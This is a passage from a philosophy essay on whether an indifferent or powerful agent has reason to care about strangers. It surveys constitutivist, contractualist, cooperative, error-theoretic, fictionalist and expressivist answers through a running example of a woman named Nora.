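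Korsgaard also holds that pain is the perception of a reason to change one's condition, and that pity is the perception of a reason to change someone else's. Nora vividly imagines the man's pain but feels no pity, so on this view she fails to perceive a reason. But this assumes that his pain gives her a reason, which is what step 6 was meant to establish.

If the argument succeeds, Nora's power makes no difference. An empress who needed nobody's help would still have to endorse reasons in order to act, so she would also have to value other people's humanity.

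### Smith's ideal agents

Michael Smith also argues from what it is to be an agent, but not from how people think of themselves. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people whose desires were beyond rational criticism would all end up with the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains why that argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who make their own views consistent and carefully consider each other's objections. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them started from better premises without already knowing what is worth desiring.

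Smith's new argument, in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), starts from the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in living off its host. Similarly, Smith thinks, a good agent is good at finding out what the world is like and satisfying its desires.

1. An ideal agent has the greatest possible ability to gain knowledge and satisfy her desires, and she has it securely, not by luck.
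2. Her earlier self could ruin this ability, for example by deceiving her later self or neglecting her health.
3. So to be secure, she must want to maintain her future abilities and not to interfere with her use of them.
4. Other agents could also deceive her, obstruct her or fail to help her develop her abilities.
5. So she is secure only among agents who reliably want everyone to have these abilities and do not want to interfere with anyone's use of them.
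6. Since the other agents must be ideal too, every ideal agent has these two desires.
7. What anyone has reason to do is what an ideal version of her would want her to do in her circumstances.
8. So everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, as well as a reason to do what she likes.

Smith uses this argument against Bernard Williams's view that basic desires are never rational or irrational. Smith holds that an agent who lacks the desire to help is open to criticism even if she knows everything else and is consistent. His view is close to what Nora's sister says, and it means that Nora could have reflected without error in the ordinary sense and still fall short.

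Smith's conclusion does not make every pain a reason to help. He says that extreme agony can prevent someone from acting, that a very faint pain does not interfere at all, and that there is no sharp line between them. A man who cannot use his hand and is in too much pain to think seems to need the kind of help Smith has in mind. Other reasons may also outweigh the reason to help. In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith describes a man on his way to a play he has always wanted to see, who meets someone struggling with parcels and would miss his train if he helped. Smith allows that he may go to the play, but Nora would have to give up much less, since she would only have to cross the road.

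An agent might instead try to secure her abilities by dominating everyone. Smith replies that her success would be fragile, because other people would interfere with her if she lost her power. She would be safer if they wanted to leave her alone than if they were merely afraid of her.

This is a good reason for Nora to want kind neighbours, but it does not obviously require her to be kind herself. She would be at least as secure if everyone else helped her and she helped nobody. Smith can answer that her indifference makes *other* people less secure, so they could not be ideal in her company. But a knife can leave other knives blunt without being a worse knife. Smith therefore has to show that we should judge agents as members of a community rather than individually. He has some grounds for this, since nobody becomes a capable agent without being cared for as a child. But this shows only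 that Nora needed help, not that she is defective as an agent if she gives none.

### Shmagents

Philosophers call Korsgaard and Smith constitutivists because both try to derive reasons from what constitutes agency. In 2006 David Enoch objected to all constitutivist views. A player who moves her pawns backwards is not playing chess, but she may say she is playing a different game, shmess, and ask why she should play chess instead. Similarly, if agents have to value humanity, Nora can say she is happy to be a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without that requirement. She seems to need a reason to be an agent, and Enoch argues that the nature of agency cannot provide one.

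The usual reply is that Nora can ask this question only as an agent. She can quit a chess game and still decide what to do next, but she cannot stop being an agent and still ask what she has reason to do, because asking for reasons and weighing the answers are things agents do.

Enoch does not think this solves the problem. If prison guards forced a man to play chess every day, he would make legal moves to avoid punishment, but being unable to leave the game would not give him a reason to try to win.

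Some constitutivists base the authority of their standards on the fact that nobody can escape agency. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where this authority comes from, and that Enoch's objection is weaker than it seems. Silverstein denies that agency has to validate itself. It seems possible for agents to have reasons even if nothing gives them a reason to be agents. A father, for example, has reasons to feed his daughter even if he had no particular reason to become a father.

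The reply that nobody can ask the question from outside agency works best for very minimal standards. Nora cannot deliberate without treating something as a reason, so it would be odd for her to ask why she should. But she deliberates every day without wanting to help strangers. She can escape Smith's conclusion without becoming a shmagent, by remaining an ordinary agent and asking why she should be more like an ideal one. Being a poor example of a kind does not by itself give something a reason to improve, as with a tapeworm that is bad at living off its host.

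Smith can answer that, on his theory, having a reason to do something just is having an ideal self who would want one to do it. Nora would then be asking for a reason to do what she has reason to do. This answer is consistent, but it depends on Smith's account of reasons being better than Williams's. Smith postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

### Whether immorality is inconsistent

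Another way to argue against Nora is to look for a contradiction in her own commitments. R. M. Hare, whose work Smith also discusses, tried this in 1952. Hare thought that someone who calls an act wrong expresses an overriding desire about all cases of the same kind, whoever is involved. A person who imagined being each of the people affected might find that she could no longer hold that desire. But Hare admitted that some people, whom he called amoralists, have no such universal desires, and he thought that no argument could change them. Nora has already imagined being the people affected, and if she makes no moral judgements, Hare's argument can't show that she contradicts herself.

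Julia Markovits made a more ambitious attempt in *Moral Reason* (2014). Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, sets out her argument in four steps.

1. What a person values after rational deliberation gives her reasons.
2. She has to explain why her values have this power.
3. It is not an adequate explanation that each person's values give reasons to that person but need not give any to others.
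4. The only coherent explanation is that she is valuable, and that what valuable beings rationally value is valuable. Other people are valuable in the same way, so their values give her reasons too.

Like Korsgaard, Markovits moves from what a person values to the value of the person. But she argues that the person's value best explains something the person already accepts, that valuing things gives her reasons. Markovits thinks it would be arbitrary to treat it as one unexplained fact that valuing pomegranates gives someone a reason to eat them, and as another that valuing Parcheesi, a board game, gives her a reason to play it. Sobel replies that a subjectivist can give one general explanation: whatever people rationally value gives them reasons.

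Markovits thinks that explanation would still be dogmatic. She imagines someone who cares only about stamp collecting and dismisses almost everything other people value. Sobel agrees that a collector would be arrogant to think that her own interest in stamps gives everyone reasons while other people's interests give nobody any. But a collector can think that stamps give her reasons and music gives a musician reasons. She would then treat everyone's values alike, though she would have no reason to help the musician.

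Markovits also suspects that we can recognise a father's special reason to benefit his own child only if we think it is good in general that people benefit their children. Sobel points out that she offers this as a suspicion, and that one could deny it without contradiction. He also notes that "incoherent" can mean either self-contradictory or merely untidy, so Nora's values could be untidy without being inconsistent.

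Sobel's criticism succeeds against the claim that immorality is always inconsistent. He does not claim to show that Markovits's explanation is wrong, and some people may find it more satisfying than his. But Nora can reject a satisfying explanation without contradicting herself. Her position would not change if she became powerful, because the argument is about what she believes, not what she needs from anyone.

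### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against realism appeared earlier, agrees with Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, that values come from the standpoint of beings who value things. But Street's constructivism is Humean. She thinks that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts, so different starting values can lead to different reasons.

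Street thinks a person can believe she has a reason to do something when she doesn't. Suppose a woman says she has most reason to get to Rome tonight and knows that flying is the only way, but insists she has no reason whatever to fly. Street would say that she does not really judge that she should get to Rome, because part of valuing an end is taking the necessary means seriously. Such requirements apply to everyone who values anything, so Street also derives something from the nature of valuing.

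But these requirements concern only how a person's values fit together, not which values she starts with, just as the rules of logic determine what follows from premises without supplying any. Her starting values come from evolution, upbringing and chance, which could have given her different ones. Street therefore expects no substantive conclusion to hold for every possible agent, and she accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula could exist.

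Korsgaard would ask such an agent whether it matters that he lives up to his own values, and would say that he must answer by valuing humanity. Street replies that if someone sets aside all his values at once, he has no standard left by which to answer. The question is then like asking how far away a town is without saying from where. If he keeps some of his values, he can use those to answer, and they need not include humanity.

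On Street's view, whether Nora has a reason to care depends on what her values commit her to. If she cared about her friends simply because they can suffer, she would have the same reason to care about strangers. But if she cares about them because of the years they have spent together, that gives her no reason to care about a man she has never met. In the case as described, her sister cannot truly say that Nora has a reason to care, although the sister may have good reason, given her own values, to keep trying to change Nora's mind. Street's view explains why people's reasons matter to them, but in doing so it gives up the claim that everyone has reasons to be moral.

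### Demands that presuppose equal standing

In the arguments so far, the proposed source of authority lies within each agent. Stephen Darwall, from whom Carlsmith borrowed the distinction between counsel and command, looks for that source in the demands people make on one another.

Darwall argues that someone who makes a moral demand presupposes that he has the standing to make it, and that the other person can recognise this standing and hold herself to the demand without being threatened. By contrast, a robber with a gun only has to assume that his victim is afraid. When the injured man tells Nora to help him, he treats her as someone who can answer for what she does, and therefore as someone who could make demands on him too. Darwall concludes that anyone who makes moral demands is committed to the equal standing of everyone who can make and respond to them.

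This gives Korsgaard's argument about the tormentor a firmer basis, because it depends on what people do when they complain rather than on how hard it is to ignore a voice. Nora probably tells strangers who stand on her foot to get off, and she means more than that she would prefer it. If she thinks they owe it to her as a person, she cannot consistently deny that they can make claims on her.

But a presupposition can be false. A child who writes to Father Christmas presupposes that he exists. Darwall can answer that people cannot give up this presupposition without also giving up resentment, blame, promises and much of friendship. Rejecting it would therefore mean losing a lot, but that does not prove it true. The presupposition also does not settle what people may demand. Nora could agree that strangers have the same standing as she does and still insist that all anyone may demand is to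 be left alone. Her sister needs a further principle to show that the man may also demand help.

Now suppose Nora is powerful, with guards, private doctors and enough money never to need a favour. She could get strangers to do what she wants by threatening them, without claiming to be entitled to it. She would then not make the demands on strangers that Darwall's argument starts from. If he is right about standing, the man in the road still has it, but Darwall can no longer show that Nora contradicts herself by ignoring the man.

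### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. On this view, a demand is valid if each person could justify the principles behind it to every other person, even if nobody has actually agreed to them.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues cannot free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would disappoint millions of viewers. A utilitarian might add up their disappointments and, if there were enough viewers, leave Jones where he is until the match ends. Scanlon instead compares the objections of individuals. Jones has a much stronger objection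 to a principle that leaves him in pain than any one viewer has to a principle that interrupts the match, so his colleagues should free him.

The test also gives a clear answer about Nora. She could object to a principle that requires people to prevent serious suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice, because she would have to cross the road. The man could object to any principle that let her leave him there, and his objection is far stronger. So she ought to help him. For Scanlon, this holds even if she doesn't want to help, because he thinks what people can reasonably reject depends on the reasons they have, not on what they happen to care about.

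Power does not exempt an agent from moral requirements on Scanlon's account, because the agreement he describes is not a bargain in which stronger parties get better terms. He imagines people negotiating over water rights in a county where one landowner already controls most of the water. It might be foolish for the others to annoy him by asking for a guaranteed minimum, since he does not need their cooperation. Yet their request would still be reasonable, and he could not reasonably refuse it just because he can.

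Some critics think the test adds nothing. They say it is wrong to leave Jones in pain because of what the pain is like, not because he could reject a principle that allowed it. Scanlon can reply that Jones's pain gives his colleagues a reason to help, while the fact that they could not justify leaving him there explains why they would *wrong* him by doing so. This resembles Adams's distinction between goodness and obligation, except that they owe the explanation to Jones, not God.

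Nora can also ask why she should care about being able to justify herself to strangers. Scanlon answers that living with others on terms they could not reasonably reject is a valuable relationship of mutual recognition, which everyone has reason to want. Nora does not want it, so his answer depends on his realism about reasons, which he defends separately. If Street is right that reasons depend on a person's own values, Nora may have no reason to care whether the man could object.

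### Cooperation and power

Joe Carlsmith considers a kind of agreement that doesn't require shared values. People and Clippy have no values in common, but both could benefit from rules that prevent destructive fights and let each pursue its own ends. Carlsmith suggests that a wide range of agents have strong reasons to commit to such rules and enforce them.

This would let him appeal to shared rules when he tells the men in the alley to stop beating their victim. He would be speaking for rules that let agents in general pursue what they care about, not just for his own preferences. He would also show the men some respect by treating them as members of a community whose rules they have broken, rather than as he would treat tigers or avalanches.

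Cooperation could also give Nora a reason to help strangers. Suppose that helping someone takes 1 unit of trouble and that getting help when she needs it saves her 50. If she has to help ten times for every time she needs help, a rule of mutual aid saves her 50 units of trouble for every 10 she takes on. She has good reason to support the rule even though she cares nothing for the people she helps. This would be a reason to cross the road, but not to care about the man, so it would support only part of what her sister says.

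Such a reason seems to disappear when Nora can break the rule without anyone noticing. David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from agreements among self-interested people, answered that people are partly transparent to one another. If others can usually tell who would cheat, a person who wants their cooperation does best to become someone who really would keep her agreements. But his answer gives no such reason to a person who hides her intentions well.

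The powerful Nora is a harder case. She has her own doctors, so she gains nothing from a rule of mutual aid and still loses 10 by following it. Bargaining between unequal agents raises the same problem. Suppose Clippy and some human settlers both want a planet that is worth 100 to whoever has all of it and 50 to whoever has half. They can divide it equally, or they can fight and the winner takes whatever is left.

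| Clippy's chance of winning | Amount the fight destroys | Clippy's average result from fighting | The settlers' average result from fighting | Each side's share if they divide equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 40 | 54 | 6 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

When the two sides are equally strong, both do better by dividing the planet equally than by fighting. When Clippy has a 90% chance of winning, it does better by fighting than by accepting half. Both sides would still prefer a 70–30 split in Clippy's favour to a fight, so they have reason to make a deal. If Clippy is certain to win and fighting destroys nothing, the settlers have nothing to offer it.

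Smith objects that Gauthier's theory, and a related one by Gilbert Harman, limit moral obligations to too few people. Harman bases obligations on intentions that people share, but Smith points out that powerful, selfish people may have no need to share any. The theory would then imply that they have no obligations, which Smith thinks is plainly false. This result is strange because the people who can do the most harm are the most likely to be exempt, though a defender of Harman could accept it and say that other people may still resist the powerful.

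Carlsmith suggests that the rules might come from an idealised perspective, like Rawls's, in which agents do not know their own position. If Nora did not know whether she would be powerful or lying in the road, she would have good reason to choose a rule of mutual aid. But she does know, and as Dworkin's example of the painting showed, what someone would have agreed to in ignorance need not bind her later. The rule may be fair, but Nora would still need a reason to be fair when fairness leaves her worse off.

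Carlsmith does not claim that cooperative norms capture everything people mean by moral authority. He writes that his own reaction to the beating feels less like an appeal to useful rules than like God roaring in anger. Under these norms, the man in the road can still truthfully tell the powerful Nora that she is breaking a rule nearly everyone has reason to uphold. But if she will never need help from anyone, she may be one of the few people without that reason.

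## Error theory, fictionalism and expressivism

Perhaps none of these arguments applies to the powerful Nora. If so, it matters what her sister was doing when she said that Nora ought to care. Error theorists think the sister was claiming an authority over Nora that nothing has, so what she said is untrue. Expressivists think she was expressing an attitude or a plan, which requires no such authority.

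### The argument for error theory

European explorers in the South Pacific met people who called certain things *tapu*. *The Myth of Morality* (Joyce 2001) explains that the word meant more than "morally forbidden", because something tapu carried a kind of pollution, which could spread by touch and which people usually removed by ritual washing. An explorer who did not believe in this pollution would conclude that nothing was tapu, even though the islanders agreed about where to apply the word. Similarly, European chemists could point to any flame as an example of phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned, but no such substance existed.

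Only some false beliefs ruin a concept. To identify them, Joyce suggests asking whether we would still translate a foreign word by one of ours if its speakers rejected the belief. If foreign chemists used a word much as we use "phlogiston" but denied that things store the stuff and release it when they burn, we would not think they were talking about phlogiston. Joyce calls a belief non-negotiable when rejecting it would rule out the translation in this way.

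An error theorist about morality has to find a non-negotiable belief behind moral talk and show that it is false. Joyce's argument, which Gerritsen (2022) summarises in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, goes roughly as follows.

1. If someone has a moral obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it that does not depend on what she wants.
2. All reasons for acting depend on what the agent wants.
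3. So nobody has any moral obligations.

J. L. Mackie reached the same conclusion by asking what "good" means. He thought that to call something good is to say that it satisfies requirements of some kind. A good chess move, for example, satisfies requirements that come from the aim of winning. Morally good acts would have to satisfy requirements that don't come from anyone's aims, and Mackie thought such requirements were too strange to exist.

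Both philosophers accept Foot's point that some rules, such as those of etiquette, apply even to people who have no reason to keep them. Joyce thinks that when people call an act morally wrong, they mean more than that it breaks such a rule.

Joyce also considers a version of the argument based on motivation, in which moral talk presupposes that anyone who judges an act obligatory has some motive to do it. He thinks this presupposition is false, because some villains seem to pursue evil as such. Aaron, in Shakespeare's *Titus Andronicus*, dies repenting of any good deed he may have done, which he could not do without judging some deeds good. But Joyce doubts that moral talk depends on this presupposition, so he relies on the argument about reasons.

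If that argument succeeds, it is untrue that Nora morally ought to care about strangers. It is also untrue that morality permits her not to, because there are no moral permissions either. Other claims about what she ought to do can still be true. For example, her doctor can be right that she should not have another glass of wine, given that she wants to sleep.

Parfit and Scanlon would reject premise 2. Other critics accept it and attack premise 1.

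### Whether moral talk presupposes so much

Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, argues that people could falsely assume that morality gives everyone reasons and still speak truly when they call theft wrong. Similarly, nearly everyone assumed for centuries that water was an element, yet much of what they said about water was true. He thinks that "wrong" means something like "contrary to certain standards or ends", and that speakers usually leave these unstated because their listeners share them, just as a rugby captain telling his team what to do next does not add "if you want to score".

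Joyce points out that people condemn murderers without asking what the murderers wanted. Finlay replies that this shows only that the judgement is not relative to the murderers' aims. It could still be relative to the aims of the people who condemn them. People can also call an apple bad without thinking that the apple has a reason to be better.

Arguments between people with different basic values are harder for Finlay to explain. If each person means "wrong by my standards", they are not contradicting each other. Finlay answers that such arguments are rarer than they seem. Opponents of abortion, for example, often try to show that a fetus is an innocent person, because they assume the other side also thinks it wrong to kill innocent people. When a speaker knows her listener does not share her standards, she may talk as if he did to press him to adopt them.

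Joyce also appeals to blame, since he thinks that to blame someone is to judge that she ignored reasons that applied to her. Finlay points out that we do not normally blame people for ignoring reasons of self-interest, such as reasons to save for old age, so ignoring reasons is not enough for blame. He suggests that we may blame people for having a character that does not respond to things that matter to us. If so, people can blame Nora without supposing that she has a reason to change.

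Finlay's account fits much everyday moral talk. Two colleagues can agree that their manager treated a cleaner badly without believing that every possible agent has a reason to be kind to cleaners. But the account fits Nora's sister less well, because she knows that Nora does not share her concern for strangers and still insists that Nora has a reason to help them. Finlay can agree that Nora's indifference is wrong by her sister's standards, but he agrees with Joyce that those standards give Nora no reason if they connect with nothing she cares about. So error theory could be false of ordinary moral talk and still be true of the sister's bolder claim.

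### What error theorists advise

An error theorist still has to decide what to do with her moral beliefs. The options philosophers have proposed include abolishing morality, treating it as a fiction and continuing to believe it (Svoboda 2015).

Joel Marks, who had defended Kant's ethics for most of his career, wants people to stop using moral language. In Philosophy Now, he rejects redefining words like "wrong" to refer to the rules of a particular society, because he thinks people are so used to hearing them as absolute that a new definition would not change how they think. His proposal goes further than Anscombe's advice to drop the moral "ought", since she still hoped to describe people as just or unjust.

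In a later essay, *Desirism*, Marks describes seeing a man kick a dog for fun. The man, the injury and the dog's distress are real, but Marks now thinks that the wrongness is only his own aversion projected onto the scene. He recommends, rather than commands, that people replace moral judgement with informed desire by examining what they want in the light of logic, study and experience, and then doing what they find themselves moved to do.

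Marks hopes that people who see their disputes as clashes of desire will compromise more and condemn each other less. He admits that two people can examine their desires equally well and still disagree. Someone who learns how sensitive dogs are may stop wanting to kick them, but a sadist may enjoy kicking them more. Marks also concedes that his regard for rationality is itself a preference, and that it is "not at all obvious" that desirism would work better than morality. He now recommends compassion as well. Nora has already examined her desires, so Marks can only add that he would like her to be more compassionate.

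Joyce thinks that abolishing morality would waste something useful. In *Moral Fictionalism*, he imagines David, an error theorist who is sickened by the thought of anyone punching babies. If someone asks David about it, he may say "that's just morally wrong" to save a long explanation. A more committed fictionalist thinks in moral terms, lets herself feel guilt and moral anger, and forgets most of the time that she is pretending. If somebody presses her seriously, she admits that none of it is true. If everyone in a society did this, nobody would be lying, because everyone would know that moral statements were a kind of make-believe.

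Joyce recommends the pretence mainly because it can strengthen self-control. Nora's brother can usually find a reason why one more whisky will do no harm tonight. If he simply thinks it would be wrong to let his daughter see him drunk again, he may never start making excuses.

A third option is to keep believing in morality. Jonas Olson, whose view Gerritsen describes, suggests that error theorists go on holding moral beliefs in everyday life and believe error theory only when doing philosophy. Joyce objects that people generally do better by aiming at true beliefs, and that holding on to beliefs against the evidence would weaken this habit. Olson's advice may also be hard to follow, since most people cannot make themselves believe something just because it would help.

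### Whether a known fiction can steady anyone

Joyce concludes that a moral fiction could affect what people do even if they know it is false, since people cry over characters they know are invented and advertisers profit from jingles. Morris (2025), in *Morality*, a review of Joyce's most recent book, doubts that it would have much effect when people need it most. The fictionalist wants moral rules to end deliberation, but she also knows that she adopted them for their usefulness and may revise them if they lose it. Someone who is strongly tempted to break a rule has a strong motive to remember this.

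A moral fiction would probably work like a kitchen clock that people set five minutes fast so that they won't be late. The clock can help as long as they only glance at it, but on a morning when they badly want to stay in bed, they subtract the five minutes. Similarly, the fiction could help the brother on evenings when he acts from habit, but help him less when he really wants a drink and starts to argue with himself. Unlike a true believer, who can also make excuses, he could tell himself that the rule was never real.

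Morris also questions whether morality is worth preserving. He cites a 2016 study of 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee, in which seven of the ten countries that most emphasized morality in daily life had above-average approval of violence, while eight of the ten that least emphasized it were below average. This does not show that moral thinking makes people violent, since insecurity could encourage both. But Joyce's advice depends on the fiction doing more good than harm, and he too would need evidence for that.

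A fictionalist also has to choose which morality to pretend to believe. Gerritsen argues that if she adopts a fiction because it serves her preferences, she should adopt the one that serves them best, which is unlikely to be the morality she used to believe. The result would resemble Gauthier's agreement among self-interested people and leave out many familiar obligations. Schwarz, in *Moral fictionalism, cooperation, and motivation*, adds that people cannot choose a fiction for the whole group. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish prisoners would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Similarly, a selfish person would do best if everyone else took morality seriously while she adopted a fiction in which only her interests counted.

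Schwarz points out that most people's desires are not purely selfish. Someone who cares about animals can choose a fiction that protects them. But he asks whether she cares about animals partly because she believes they matter morally. If so, giving up the belief might weaken the desire that her choice of fiction depends on.

Nora has no such desire, and the powerful Nora does not expect to need help. If her sister invited her to join the pretence, she would have no reason to accept.

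### Judging as a kind of planning

Svoboda also mentions "revolutionary expressivism", the proposal that error theorists should reform moral language so that it expresses attitudes instead of false beliefs. He attributes it to Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge. Ordinary expressivists think no reform is needed because moral language already expresses attitudes.

In 1936, A. J. Ayer compared saying that stealing is wrong to naming the act in a tone of disapproval. This comparison seems too crude. Joyce remarks that a hospital ethics committee member who gave her opinions as cheers and grunts would appal her colleagues. He also notes that moral statements look like assertions in almost every way, since people call them true or false and argue about them as they do about facts.

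Later expressivists describe more complicated states of mind. Smith explains that someone who judges a state of affairs good may want it to come about, want other people to want it too, and dislike it when they don't. When Nora's sister says that Nora ought to care, she may be expressing both a wish that the man get help and a wish that Nora want this too. On this view, Nora can fail to care without having made a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, a speaker in *An ethical dialogue* says of a skilful swindler, "It is his heart that is wrong, not his head."

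The philosopher Allan Gibbard writes in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009) that normative beliefs are "states of planning", or restrictions on such states. People can plan for situations that they will never be in. Sherlock Holmes cannot decide what his landlady, Mrs Hudson, will do, but he can decide what to do if he were in exactly her position. In the same way, Nora's sister can plan to cross the road if she were in exactly Nora's position, with Nora's friendships and Nora's indifference to strangers. To say that Nora ought to *care*, her sister also needs something like a plan for what to feel in that position.

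Her sister's plan covers Nora's whole situation, including her desires, so it still applies even though Nora wants to go home. This is how an expressivist explains an "ought" that applies to someone whatever she wants. Nora plans to keep walking in the same situation, so the sisters disagree about what to do there. But her sister's plan does not give Nora a motive, and it need not connect with anything she values.

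### Wrong even if everyone approved

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn denies that expressivism implies that cruelty is wrong only because people disapprove of it, or that it would be fine if everyone came to enjoy it. He calls his approach quasi-realism because it starts from attitudes and tries to justify saying most of what realists say. In *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, Blackburn (2002) replies to Mackie that nothing is wrong with ordinary moral talk, and that the philosopher is mistaken to demand some further fact behind it.

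Blackburn reads the sentence "cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" as a moral judgement about an imagined situation. A person who says it is expressing her own present disapproval of cruelty in that situation. She is not predicting what people there would think, since they all approve of cruelty.

By contrast, she objects to driving on the left in France but not in Britain, because her objection is to driving on a different side from everyone else. If the French all switched to the left, she would stop objecting. Her opposition to cruelty does not depend on custom, because it is a response to the victim's pain, which would be just as bad if everyone approved. So when she says that popularity does not make cruelty acceptable, she is taking a moral position about what to pay attention to, and she does not need a moral fact or an authority that would exist without people.

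The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a quasi-realist may also let people say that it is *true* that stealing is wrong, and perhaps even that stealing has the property of wrongness. This is easiest if "it is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "stealing is wrong". Smith observes that some philosophers who sympathise with anti-realism now accept that moral judgements express beliefs, which makes them hard to distinguish from realists. One remaining difference is how they explain these judgements. A realist like Enoch thinks there are moral facts for people to discover, while a quasi-realist explains moral beliefs by how people come to have certain attitudes and what they use them for.

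Quasi-realists also differ from fictionalists, although both talk like realists. According to Schwarz, a fictionalist says things that she does not believe. If someone asks her in a serious discussion whether cruelty is really wrong, she says no, whereas a quasi-realist sincerely says yes.

Caligula can likewise say that suffering would be good even if everybody hated it, just as Clippy could copy Yudkowsky's account of "right". Nora's sister can reply that he is mistaken, but for a quasi-realist this is another of her moral judgements. Blackburn cannot give her any support for her judgement against his that does not itself rely on moral judgement. He would say that she should not want such support, and that the pain of Caligula's victims is reason enough. This is a sensible reply to someone who already cares about the victims, but it is no use as an argument to Caligula.

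### The Frege–Geach problem

Expressivists also have to explain why moral arguments can be valid. Suppose the sister reasons as follows.

1. Leaving the man in the road is wrong.
2. If leaving the man in the road is wrong, then telling a friend to leave him there is wrong.
3. So telling a friend to leave him there is wrong.

Anyone who accepts the first two statements has to accept the third. But someone can accept statement 2 without disapproving of leaving the man, just as someone can say "if it is raining, the match is off" without believing that it is raining. So the words "leaving the man in the road is wrong" do not express disapproval when they come after "if". If "wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to have different meanings in statements 1 and 2, which would make the argument invalid. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege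 and Peter Geach.

Gibbard's solution to the problem, in *Thinking How to Live*, uses imaginary states of mind that he calls hyperstates. As Morton explains in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, a person in a hyperstate has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency, all of them consistent. Gibbard can then explain what a sentence means by identifying which hyperstates someone who accepts it rules out. Only four kinds of hyperstate matter for the sister's argument.

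| Plan about leaving the man | Plan about telling a friend to leave him | Compatible with statement 1 | Compatible with statement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | Yes | Yes |
| Reject | Permit | Yes | No |
| Permit | Reject | No | Yes |
| Permit | Permit | No | Yes |

Only the first row is compatible with both statements, and anyone in that state rejects telling a friend to leave the man there. So a person who accepts statements 1 and 2 is already committed to statement 3. The word "wrong" also works the same way in both places, by helping to determine which states the sentence rules out. Someone who accepts only statement 2 rules out the second row and leaves the others open.

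Gibbard's solution depends on the idea that plans can be inconsistent with each other. Here he is better placed than Ayer, because a man can want to marry someone and also want not to, but he cannot sensibly plan to do both. Permitting an act is harder to explain, because it is more than having no plan. A person who has never thought about the man in the road has no plan to leave him or to help him, but she has not judged that leaving him is all right. Gibbard has to say what it is to permit an act, and why permitting it conflicts with rejecting it, without assuming that these are opposite beliefs about whether it is wrong. Critics doubt that he can. Even so, his proposal shows that expressivists can make sense of an "if" sentence without treating it as an exclamation.

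### What the sister can say

These views differ most clearly in what they let the sister say when Nora asks whether she *really* ought to care about strangers.

| View | What the sister can say to Nora | What she can say about her own values |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism | She wants Nora to care, and here is what the man is going through | She wants these things after thinking them over |
| Fictionalism | Nora ought to care, though not if the question is a serious one about what is true | Giving up on strangers would be wrong, within a pretence that helps her keep to her aims |
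| Olson's view | Nora ought to care, which the sister believes except when she is doing philosophy | She believes in her obligations in everyday life and doubts them in the seminar room |
| Finlay's view | Nora ought to care by standards that most people share, though they may give Nora no reason | She has reason to keep to these standards because they matter to her |
| Quasi-realism | Nora really ought to care, and would still ought to if everyone shared her indifference | She would be going wrong if she stopped caring, even if she came to be glad of it |

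The quasi-realist's answer about her own values matters to many people. If someone offered the sister a pill that would make her as indifferent as Nora, she would refuse it, even if she learned that she would be happy afterwards. A quasi-realist can say that her plan for strangers also covers the case where she no longer cares about them. An abolitionist can refuse the pill too, as Carlsmith's reply to C. S. Lewis showed, but she cannot say that it would make her a morally worse person.

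### Error theory and reflective values

Even if nobody has any moral obligations, step 5 of the original argument, that Nora should follow her reflective values, needs a defence. If this "should" is moral, an error theorist has to reject it along with every other moral "should". If it is advice about how Nora can get what she wants, it depends on what she wants, and some people would rather follow their present impulses than the values they would reach after long reflection.

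In a passage that Finlay quotes, Mackie describes a categorical reason as "not being contingent upon any present desire of the agent" that the act would help to satisfy. Suppose a drinker would want what sobriety brings only after full reflection. The claim that he already has a reason to stop then seems to be a claim about a categorical reason, and Mackie thought that all such claims were false.

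Gerritsen notes that Joyce does link reasons to an idealised self in his defence of error theory. There, Joyce says a person has a reason to do something if and only if a fully informed version of her, deliberating flawlessly, would advise her to do it. This is close to step 5, but it is a separate theory of reasons, and it has to meet the parity objection by explaining why a hypothetical self should have an authority that God lacks. In his defence of fictionalism, Joyce uses a simpler theory based on the satisfaction of preferences.

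Marks avoids this difficulty because he only recommends informed desire, and Nora may ignore a recommendation. According to expressivism, someone who says that people should follow their reflective values is expressing a plan to follow their own in whatever position they might be in. Nora may adopt that plan, but her sister can reject it for the case of being Nora and plan to cross the road in that case.
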